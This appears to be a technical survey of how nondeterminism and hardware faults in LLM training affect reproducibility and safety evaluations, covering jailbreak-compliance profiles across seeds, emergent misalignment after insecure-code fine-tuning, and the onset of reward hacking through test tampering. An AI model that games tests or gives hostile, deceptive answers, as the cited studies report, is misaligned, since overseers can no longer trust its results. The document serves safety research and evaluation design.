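If a fault corrupts one step of a run, the developer's state hash records the wrong result, and a replay on healthy chips won't match it. Engineers may also be unable to reproduce a failure. Zhou and colleagues describe a run that failed on 1,024 machines but not when engineers repeated it on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. Closer monitoring can hide a fault too. Ma and colleagues had one machine that made errors at every step under light monitoring but very few when they compared every part of each layer, probably because the extra checks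 left its chips less busy.

An auditor can't tell a hardware fault from tampering by the hashes alone. If the developer saved a checkpoint after the fault, the auditor can start again from there but still can't explain the faulty step. The developer can avoid this gap by catching the fault during training and redoing the step. According to *Silent data corruption*, a page of technical notes, Google did this by making training deterministic, so it could replay and recalculate corrupted updates. Lei and colleagues flag suspicious calculations as they happen and recheck them while the GPU would otherwise be idle, which slows training by 0.86%. Their method needs deterministic kernels, because otherwise a mismatch could be ordinary rounding.

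### What a fault does to the model

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of real faults by training the same model in parallel on a defective machine and a healthy one. All 15 healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference came from the defect. In the worst case, the error in a step's gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the loss on all 15 defective machines stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. The rate of drift was similar for most defective machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. The faults seem to start a divergence that training then amplifies, much as it does after a change of layout.

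Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most defective machines, the model was about as accurate as on the healthy one but gave different answers to many individual questions. For one set of mathematics questions, training on a defective machine changed up to 42% of the answers, while shuffling the data with a new seed changed 57%. On one machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the finished model got none of them right. When spikes came earlier, training recovered. None of the tests measured refusals, but a fault that usually acts like a new seed should matter for safety about as much as a new seed does.

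In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced faults by flipping single bits in matrix multiplications. In a model with 60 million parameters, only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, noticeably affected the loss. The worst produced invalid values or gradients more than a billion times their usual size. But in their tests of individual kernels, every run with a fault ended with different weights, even when the loss looked normal. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that no fault occurred.

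### When the model writes its own training data

In pretraining, a rounding difference changes the weights but not the next batch of text. In reinforcement learning, it can also change the training data, because the model learns from answers it has just generated. If one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too, and the new answer may get a different score. The next update then starts from different weights and different text. Reinforcement learning matters for safety because developers often use it to shape refusals.

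Even a single run has a numerical problem here. Most systems generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with another, such as PyTorch's FSDP. Both use the same weights, but their kernels and layouts differ, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. A basic update has the form

θ ← θ + μ · R(a) · ∇ log π_train(a), where a comes from π_sample

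Here θ is the weights, μ is the learning rate, a is the answer and R(a) is its score. The formula assumes that the generating program's probabilities, π_sample, equal the training program's, π_train. When they differ, the model learns from answers that a slightly different model would have given.

The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio π_train(a) / π_sample(a), so an answer that the generating program produces too often counts for less. Over a long answer, this ratio can become extreme. If the training program gives every token a probability just 0.1% lower, a 1,000-token answer is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 times as likely. Many systems therefore apply the ratio to each token separately and cap large values. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the per-token version corrects for the probability of the next token but not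 for the probability of the text before it.

*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared ordinary systems with VeXact, in which the two programs agree exactly. The mismatch alone destabilized training in a wide range of setups, but careful combinations of existing corrections came close to VeXact's performance. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists other partial remedies, including reusing the recorded expert choices in mixture-of-experts models and switching both programs from bfloat16 to fp16. Fp16 keeps ten binary digits after the leading one instead of seven, so its rounding errors are typically eight times smaller. These remedies may be enough for a developer who only wants stable training, but they don't make the run repeatable.

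### One order of addition for both programs

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, removed the cause of the mismatch. The generating program typically splits each matrix multiplication across several GPUs for speed, while the training program often doesn't split it. Batch-invariant kernels can't fix the resulting mismatch, because they keep the order of addition fixed only for a given number of GPUs. For example, one GPU adds four pieces in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs add a pair each and then combine the sums, as (a + b) + (c + d).

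The team's tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) always add in pairs, even on one GPU. On four GPUs, each GPU holds one piece of the sum, and they add the same pairs over the network. Longer sums use a larger tree of the same kind.

The test used twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count, with a fixed random seed. On a set of contest problems, Qwen3-8B gave twelve different answers per problem with ordinary kernels, about eight with batch-invariant kernels, and one when TBIK was added. Together, the two sets of kernels increased running time by 22 to 63%. TBIK fixes the order of addition but not how a chip rounds, so a different type of chip could still produce different bits.

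In a reinforcement-learning experiment, the two programs then agreed exactly throughout training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 73% accuracy on school mathematics problems, compared with 68% with batch-invariant kernels alone and 60% with ordinary ones. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the gain may not carry over to larger systems.

### Repeating the whole run

Even when two programs agree perfectly within one run, a second run can come out differently, for example because requests reach the servers in another order. The open-source reinforcement-learning library verl has a mode meant to make whole runs match. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, explain that this mode combines repeatable training kernels with batch-invariant generation and gives each request its own seed. It also fixes the priority of requests and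 the way verl assigns them to servers. Python's hash function needs a fixed seed too, because it can affect the order in which a program goes through its data.

If a separate reward model scores the answers, verl sends it one request at a time, because that part of the software is not batch-invariant. Throughput falls by 10 to 30% without a reward model and can fall much further with one. Hu and colleagues advise against using the mode in production.

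verl's "full determinism" mode does not guarantee full determinism, because verl only prints a warning and continues when an operation has no repeatable version. PyTorch's strict setting would stop with an error. The end-to-end test in verl's documentation uses a policy model of half a billion parameters and runs for five steps on two GPUs.

The mode also works only when the model gives a single answer to each prompt. An agent that uses tools alternates between generating text and waiting for results, and the waiting times vary, so its requests reach the server in a different order each time. The varying order may be inherent to such tasks, as Hu and colleagues say, but it needn't change the answers. With batch-invariant kernels, a request's result should depend only on the weights, its text and its random numbers. verl, however, bases the random numbers partly on which server handles the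 request. A seed based on the task and turn number would remove that dependence, although the tool could still return something different.

### What developers have to log

A replay of a reinforcement learning run can either regenerate everything, including the model's answers, or reuse the recorded answers and scores and recalculate only the updates. The second option requires much less control over the system, but it doesn't show that the model produced the recorded answers.

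| What varies | What to record | What a replay can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Every token, its seed and the version of the weights | Reuse the tokens, or regenerate them with matching kernels |
| Order in which answers finish | Contents and order of each training batch | Rebuild the same batches |
| Tools in a closed test environment | Software image, commands and results | Reuse the results, or often rerun the commands |
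| Live websites and outside services | The full response | Reuse it, without proof that the site sent it |
| Model graders | Scores, prompts and the grader's version | Rerun the grader if its weights are available |
| Human interventions | The step, the checkpoint and the change | Make the same change at the same step |

Asynchronous systems, which keep generating while the weights change, need especially detailed records. One answer can contain tokens from two versions of the model, so replaying the run requires a record of where the switch happened.

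*DeepSeek-V4* describes two logs of this kind, which its developers built mainly to survive interruptions. The first saves each token as soon as the model generates it, so the system can continue an interrupted answer. Resampling the answer from scratch would bias training towards short answers. Suppose half of all answers are short, and an interruption comes when only those have finished. If the system resamples the rest, half of them will be short too, bringing the total to 75%. Regenerating them with the original seed and deterministic, batch-invariant kernels would also avoid the bias, but would repeat computation that the log makes unnecessary.

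The second log records every command an agent runs in its test environment, along with the result. After an interruption, the system returns the saved results instead of running the commands again, which matters for commands that would do something different the second time, such as deleting a file. The developers say they can faithfully reproduce any past session from this log. A session that depended on a live website could be reproduced only by using the old page saved in the log.

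Graders can be harder to preserve than tools. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek's model grades its own answers, and reinforcement learning trains its grading and its answering together. Reproducing an old score therefore requires the weights the model had when it gave that score. In the last stage, more than ten specialist models act as teachers for the final model, so a full replay would also need all of their weights. If a developer rents a grader from another company, that grader may change or disappear, and the developer would then have only the recorded scores.

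Some interventions follow a fixed rule. When the loss spiked during DeepSeek-V4's pretraining, the system automatically rolled training back a short way and, for a while, chose experts using slightly older weights. A bitwise replay would reproduce the spike and trigger the same response at the same step. If a run differed slightly, it might not spike there, and training would then continue without the intervention.

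Engineers have to write down their decisions, because rerunning the program won't reproduce them. The record should include abandoned attempts. If a developer restarts several times from one checkpoint and keeps the run that looks best, a replay of that run can match it bit for bit without showing that the other runs existed.

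## Does the same recipe produce the same safety behaviour

A developer who repeats the same recipe from scratch gets a different run, so a safety test of the first model may not apply to the second. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how different two such models can be.

### 150 models, 20 answers to each prompt

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models from the Allen Institute for AI. It covers 25 recipes that differ in their pretraining data. For each recipe, there are three models with a billion parameters each, trained with different seeds that set both the initial weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, shuffling the examples with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models.

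Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each at temperature 1, and a judge model, WildGuard, classified which answers were refusals. If a model refuses in 15 of its 20 answers to a prompt, its compliance rate on that prompt is 25%. The 3,212 rates form a profile of the model's weaknesses. The team compared profiles using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The correlation doesn't measure whether one model complies more often overall.

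Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so even a model compared with itself would score below 1. To correct for this, the team split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the halves with each other. If that correlation is h, the reliability of all 20 answers is

ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b is

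r / √(ρₐρ_b)

For one recipe, pairs of models that shared a pretraining run had a raw correlation of 0.930. Correcting for a typical reliability of 0.945 raises this to 0.984. For pairs with different pretraining seeds, the same correction raises the correlation from 0.767 to 0.812.

### What a new pretraining run changes

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation, 25 recipes |
|---|---|
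| The pretraining run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| The recipe, but not the pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the pretraining seed | 0.779 |

A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data on top of that lowered it by only another 0.032. The new seed had the larger effect in all 25 recipes. The result also held with different safety data. When the team replaced the safety examples for one recipe, the drop from a new pretraining seed was 0.178 instead of 0.175.

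A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and give in to the strongest attacks. Some prompts combine a limited set of requests with a limited set of attack templates, so the team could estimate the average effect of each request and template and subtract it. On those prompts, the gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

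Differences between runs matter less to an attacker who wants a set of prompts that mostly work than to one who wants the single best attack. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a different run of the same recipe. The second model complied 93% as often as the first, so most good attacks still worked. But the best of 91 attack templates often changed. It stayed the same in 67% of pairs of models when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining seed changed.

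The profile is also distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The team took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and searched the models with the other post-training seed for the most similar profile. The closest match came from the same pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. A similar test to identify the recipe succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

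The judge, WildGuard, overcounts compliance. In an audit of answers from the 150 models, human labellers confirmed only 53% of the answers it had marked as compliant, although it missed few that were. Models that share a pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so WildGuard could make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written them. Before any correction for noise, their labels gave a gap of 0.156 between the two kinds of pair, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard gave 0.203 on the same answers. The gap is therefore probably not an artefact of the judge, though WildGuard may exaggerate it.

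### The same seed again

A new seed changes the initial weights, the data order and the rounding together, so comparing seeds cannot isolate the effect of rounding. Chang and colleagues therefore pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with bit-identical initial weights and the same data order. The recipe uses no dropout, so the seed controlled no other randomness. The two new runs could differ from each other only because the GPUs did not repeat their arithmetic exactly. They could also differ from the original because the team could not completely match its hardware and software.

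The team then gave all three base models the same safety post-training, with four seeds each. If pretraining had been deterministic, the three base models would have been identical, and their descendants would have correlated at 0.985, like any models of this recipe that share a pretraining run. The actual figure was 0.844. Different pretraining seeds gave 0.814. Nondeterminism alone therefore caused about 82% of the drop that a completely new seed causes:

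(0.985 − 0.844) / (0.985 − 0.814) ≈ 0.82

Hardware and software versions explain little of the variation between runs. The two new runs shared both, but they correlated only slightly more with each other (0.851) than with the original (0.839 and 0.842).

Two further runs tested the seed's two parts separately. One combined the original model's initial weights with another model's data order, and the other did the reverse. Sharing only one part made no detectable difference. Pairs of models correlated at 0.822 whether they shared only the initial weights or only the data order, and at 0.823 when they shared neither.

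It is less clear whether fixing both helps a little. The same-seed figure of 0.844 comes from three runs of a single seed, and its 95% interval (0.835 to 0.853) covers variation across prompts but not across runs, which looks larger. The three pairs of original models with different seeds correlated at 0.793 to 0.833. The new runs correlated at 0.814 to 0.829 with the original models from other seeds, which is closer to the same-seed figure than the average of 0.814 suggests. On harmless prompts, the same-seed models agreed less than models from different seeds (0.819 against 0.851). The apparent benefit of repeating the seed could therefore be partly luck, but only a very unusual seed would bring the correlation near 0.985.

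The models are also small. The gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only a recipe was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. This range of model sizes is too narrow to predict what happens in a frontier model. The main obstacle to testing larger models is the compute they need. A single one-billion-parameter pretraining run took about 745 H200-hours, and Chang and colleagues cite a set of seven-billion-parameter runs that took about 15,000 A100-hours each.

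Some indirect evidence comes from larger models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, each on both models' instruction data, with three seeds. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as giving a different answer when a question mentions an irrelevant number. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data. But the two pretrained models had different designs and pretraining data, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a pretraining run from the effect of its recipe.

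### How a rounding error becomes a different model

In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs of a billion-parameter model from the same weights. After the first step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed between runs, by about 2.5 parts per million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. The losses in the training log, which are printed to four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26. By step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through a full run, a rerun with the same seed was 86% as far from the original as a run with a new seed would be, and by the end this had risen to 94%.

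A toy example shows how such a small difference can matter. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is (w² − 1)²/4. The loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump between them at w = 0. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 updates the weight like this:

w ← w − 0.1 × w(w² − 1)

Close to zero, w² is negligible, so each step multiplies w by about 1.1. A run that starts at +0.0000001 ends at 1, and a run that starts at −0.0000001 ends at −1, both with the same perfect loss. Each takes about 145 steps to get a tenth of the way.

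Real networks have billions of weights and no single hump, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether something similar happens. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small image classifier until a chosen moment, copied it, changed the copy slightly and trained both deterministically on the same data in the same order. Then they mixed the two finished networks' weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If A and B are the two sets of weights, the barrier between them is the largest value of

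L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)

as α goes from 0 to 1. A barrier near zero means that the copies ended up in the same low-loss region. A large barrier means that they found separate solutions, like the two runs in the toy example.

Changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier. A change of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced a much smaller one. Halfway through training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, left any barrier. Kwok and colleagues also tried to line up the two networks by reordering their neurons, in case they had learned the same thing in a different arrangement, but this did not remove the barrier. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero, and a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not eliminate the barrier.

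According to Chang and colleagues, Summers and Dinneen also found in 2021 that flipping one bit of one initial weight in otherwise deterministic training produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source of nondeterminism. A developer who removes most of the nondeterminism from early pretraining may therefore gain very little until they remove the rest.

Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable, and the safety results fit that finding well. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of twelve models from the same base model and with the same seed, changing only how they spread part of the work over the GPUs. The finished weights differed by about a quarter as much as with a new post-training seed. But the corrected correlation between the profiles was 0.9999, and refusal rates differed by at most 2.23 points on each of the seven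 sources of test prompts. A developer who saves the base model can apparently repeat this kind of post-training on ordinary, nondeterministic software and get nearly the same pattern of refusals. Repeating the pretraining in the same way gives a noticeably different pattern.

This may not hold for every fine-tuning task. In some of Kwok and colleagues' tests on language models, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable during fine-tuning. Neither study tested post-training with reinforcement learning.

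### How often a model complies

The correlations concern which prompts a model complies with. The recipe matters more for how often it complies overall. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in the 150 models' average compliance rates among three sources.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
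| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The two results are compatible. After correcting for the judge's errors, the recipes' average compliance rates ranged from 24.6% to 34.7%. Two models from the same recipe could still have the same rate but comply with partly different prompts.

The intervals are wide because 25 recipes with three pretraining runs each is a small sample for this kind of estimate. The recipe's true share could be anywhere from small to dominant. A safer conclusion is that all three sources matter, and that someone who tests one model per recipe can't tell their effects apart.

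The post-training seed accounts for a much larger share here than its effect on the profiles would suggest. Changing that seed left the pattern almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.984, but it could still make a model somewhat more or less compliant across many prompts at once, which correlation does not measure.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Users who fine-tune a finished model face the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on two general instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They repeated each combination of model and dataset with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data and gave it 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests the model fulfilled.

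The widest spread among the many combinations was for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes, depending on the seed. Sampling probably accounts for some of that difference, because Fraser and colleagues seem to have tested at temperature 0.7. With one answer to each of 440 requests, sampling alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the scores of five identical models would typically span less than 5 points. The fine-tuning seed would then account for a good part of the 9-point spread. Its usual effect is smaller, because the other combinations had narrower spreads.

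The direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size. In every combination, fine-tuning on this harmless data made the model substantially more harmful. One run would have been enough to discover the problem, but not to measure it well or to show that a remedy reduced it by a few points.

Other fine-tuning studies disagree about how reliable a single run's result is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data, settings and test fixed and changed only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the test's usual error bar, which accounts only for the limited number of questions. By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning experiment five times, each with a different sample from the same pool of synthetic documents, and concluded that the rates from single runs were reasonable estimates. It did not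 repeat the other settings. The studies may disagree because they measured different behaviours, and a researcher can't know in advance whether a behaviour will vary much between runs.

### Misalignment on one seed but not another

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give hostile or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for it in 12 open models with two seeds each. They also trained each model on secure code to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the effect is the difference between the average scores of the insecure-code and secure-code versions. The table lists every model with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed.

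| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

For the last three models, whether a researcher reported emergent misalignment would have depended on which of the two seeds they used. But all three models moved in the same direction on both seeds, and the smaller effect merely fell short of the significance threshold, so these results don't show that the seed determines whether the effect occurs. Seed 200 gave the larger effect in all five models. If neither seed tended to give larger effects, the same seed would come out ahead in all five about once in 16 times. Perhaps seed 200 put the training examples in an order that favoured misalignment, but two seeds are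 far too few to tell.

The timing of misalignment also varied. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, because stopping there could prevent the problem. For Qwen3-235B, this checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who used the first run to decide when to stop the second would have trained 12 steps past that run's last such checkpoint. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the checkpoint was at step 8 with both seeds.

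Some differences between runs may come from the evaluation instead of the training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules to look for a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no clear case. The largest gap in alignment between runs that had learned the task equally well shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, so much of it was noise. They varied the schedule and not the seed, but noise could also look like a real difference in a seed study with few test answers.

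Models with similar overall misalignment rates can also misbehave in very different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models, using 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found examples of this. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether two seeds of one recipe can differ in this way, although the jailbreak results make it plausible.

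### When a model starts to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. When it starts depends largely on luck, because reinforcement learning can only reward a trick after the model has tried it. If a model tries a trick in 0.1% of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1.6% among 16 answers to a problem and 6.2% among 64. With the same recipe, one run may therefore start reinforcing the trick many steps before another.

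In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how consistently the same recipe leads to hacking at the same point in training, using programming problems with deliberate loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the model's answers exploited the loophole. For each of eight recipes, they trained a four-billion-parameter model with ten different seeds. Then they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, so even five complete runs predict the onset only roughly.

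The recipe still made a large difference to when hacking started. Deng and colleagues also built a simulator of how hacking spreads from problem to problem, and used it to choose new orders for the training problems. In real training runs, hacking started 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The simulator, fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, predicted the median onset with an error of 11.3%, about half that of the five real runs. It probably did better because it averages over many simulated runs, which take little compute.

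Deterministic training would not reduce this spread, since different seeds would still give different onsets. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking in models small enough to train on a CPU. Its reinforcement learning is bit-for-bit reproducible on the same machine with the same code and starting checkpoint, but the study still runs up to ten seeds per condition and reports them individually.

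With too few seeds, variation between seeds can be larger than the effect under study. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two rewards, one for accuracy and one for reasoning that faithfully reflects what the model does. It measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. Three seeds gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 with the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The average is higher with the faithfulness reward, but a study using only seed 3 would have found the opposite.

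### Is the variation harmless?

Jordan argued in 2023 that variation between training runs is mostly harmless. On this view, two runs of a good recipe are about equally good, and their answers to individual test questions differ by chance in ways that average out.

There is good evidence that the same recipe produces similar overall performance. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code, with three seeds. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the share of problems solved had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less across seeds (for example, 61.7% ± 0.5). Chang and colleagues also repeated pretraining runs with the same seed. The reruns' loss on unseen text was about as close to the original models' average as the original models' losses were to one another, even though the weights of same-seed runs ended up almost as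 far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

Average safety seems to be less stable. In a test with over 3,000 prompts, a single model's average compliance rate, as scored by the judge, typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If each prompt's rate varied independently between runs, the average would vary by less than 1 point, even if the individual rates varied as much as possible. The rates for many prompts must therefore shift together. This may be because the prompts reuse the same requests and attack templates, in which case a broader test would show less variation. It may also be because some runs really are more compliant than others of the same recipe.

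The argument also depends on the average being what matters. A chatbot's ordinary users ask all kinds of questions, so strengths and weaknesses on different questions can cancel out, but an attacker looks for a single prompt that works. Two models with the same average compliance rate but different weak spots therefore need different fixes, and a filter built around one model's weaknesses may miss the other's.

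Averaging over runs is useful to a researcher studying a recipe, but a company usually releases a single model. If hacking took over early in that model's training, its users get no benefit from the nine other runs in which it would have started later. The company can address much of this risk by testing the exact model it plans to release, and by testing again whenever it repeats the pretraining, even with the same data and seed.

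## Attributing a behaviour to a training choice

A safety test can show that a model complies with harmful requests, but not which part of its training is responsible. Suppose a developer adds a set of role-play stories to the pretraining data, and the finished model is easy to jailbreak. Asking whether the stories caused this can mean two things. Someone investigating an incident wants to know whether this run would have produced a safer model without the stories, while a developer planning the next model wants to know whether such stories tend to make models less safe.

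### One run or the recipe

Let Y(c, r) be the measured outcome of a run, such as its compliance rate. Here c is 1 if the run includes the stories and 0 if it doesn't, and r stands for everything else that varies between runs, including the seed and the rounding. The investigator's question is about

Y(1, r) − Y(0, r)

for the one r that actually occurred. The developer's question is about the average of this difference over all the values r could take.

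A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, so clinical trials compare averages over groups. Deterministic training removes that obstacle because the developer can repeat the run without the stories and keep everything else fixed. This makes the investigator's question answerable in principle. A second replay with the stories left in should match the original bit for bit, which confirms that nothing else has changed. The developer's question still needs many runs, because one value of r gives only one sample.

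Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe the same distinction in terms of prediction error. If f is the outcome of a run and f̂ is a prediction of it from the training data, the average squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first term. The second is the variance between runs, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing all the randomness makes this variance zero, so someone could in theory predict a particular run perfectly.

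"Without the stories" also needs a definition, because there are three ways to remove them, and in a sensitive run each could produce a different model. Deleting the stories moves all the later text into earlier batches. Replacing them with other text keeps the order but adds new training text. Ilyas and Engstrom instead leave each batch as it was and multiply the unwanted examples' contribution to the gradient by zero.

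### When a matched pair misleads

Removing one batch changes the weights at that step, which changes the rounding in nearly every later sum. If the batch is removed early in pretraining, the two runs can drift almost as far apart as runs with different seeds. Because both runs are deterministic, anyone who repeats the comparison will get exactly the same difference, which makes it look more reliable than it is. The developer may learn almost nothing from the result, even though it correctly answers the investigator's question.

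The one-weight model from the previous section is an extreme case. Its weight ends at 1 if it starts above zero and at −1 if it starts below. Suppose a run starts at +0.0000001, and one training example immediately pushes the weight down by 0.0000002. The run ends at −1, but without that example it would have ended at 1. If starting weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.001 and 0.001, however, the same example changes the outcome in only one run in 10,000.

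In general, the difference between two runs has two parts:

observed difference = typical effect of the choice + (deviation of run A − deviation of run B)

A deviation is the difference between a run's outcome and the average for its recipe. If both deviations have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the part in brackets has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − ρ)). Using the same seed for both runs helps only if it makes them deviate in the same direction, so that ρ is well above zero. The same-seed reruns by Chang and colleagues suggest that ρ is low for changes early in pretraining, but it is probably much higher for changes late in training.

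A developer can check for this with a placebo, a change at the same step that shouldn't matter, such as swapping two ordinary web pages. If several placebos move the compliance rate as much as removing the stories does, the original comparison is no evidence that the stories' content mattered. In the ByteDance case, only some of ten runs from one checkpoint had a loss spike. If the engineers had removed a batch from one of the runs that went on normally, they could easily have wrongly blamed that batch for the spikes.

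Repeating a run exactly is most useful when an engineer can trace each step between cause and effect. OpGuard's users do this when they trace a wrong number back to a faulty kernel, but nobody can yet trace a model's refusal back through pretraining in the same way.

### How many runs a five-point effect needs

Chang and colleagues' results show how noisy a comparison of two recipes can be. One model estimates its recipe's average compliance rate with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Errors in two independent estimates combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference between two recipes, with one model each, has a standard error of

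√(3.44² + 3.44²) ≈ 4.9 points

With three base models per recipe, each recipe's estimate has a standard error of 1.99 points, and the difference between two recipes has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The averages for the 25 recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so two recipes chosen at random typically differ by about 5 points, roughly the same as the standard error when comparing one model from each. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons gave the opposite order from the averages of all six models per recipe.

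*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed per recipe:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + z) × σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the true effect, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and 1.96 is the value for the usual 5% significance level. z is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect and 1.28 for a 90% chance. With σ = 3.44 and Δ = 5, the formula gives 8 runs per recipe for an 80% chance and 10 for a 90% chance. The table assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve.

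| Runs per recipe | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a true 5-point effect | Chance that the worse recipe looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 18% | 15% |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 43% | 4% |
| 8 | 1.7 points | 83% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 90% | Under 0.1% |

The formula treats σ as known. A researcher who has to estimate it from the same runs needs about one more per recipe.

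Each run has to include its own pretraining, because pretraining caused about 63% of the variance within Chang and colleagues' recipes. If that share is roughly right, even an unlimited number of post-training seeds on one base model would leave an error of about 2.7 points per recipe. Ten pretraining runs for each of two recipes would take about 15,000 H200-hours at the billion-parameter scale, and far more for a larger model.

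### Repeated seeds as a noise floor

When a developer can't afford that many runs, a few repetitions of one recipe still give a noise floor, an estimate of how much results vary when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* had no such estimate when it fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and saw little improvement in accuracy. It blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Eventually it trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than every difference between datasets and recipes that it had been trying to explain.

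They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These seed counts are uncertain because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Their estimate was 4.4 points, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. The scores may not follow a bell curve, since two were nearly equal and the third was far lower. Most of the decline in the low run was on logic questions, where the share of true statements that the model recognized as true fell from 84.7% to 17.3%.

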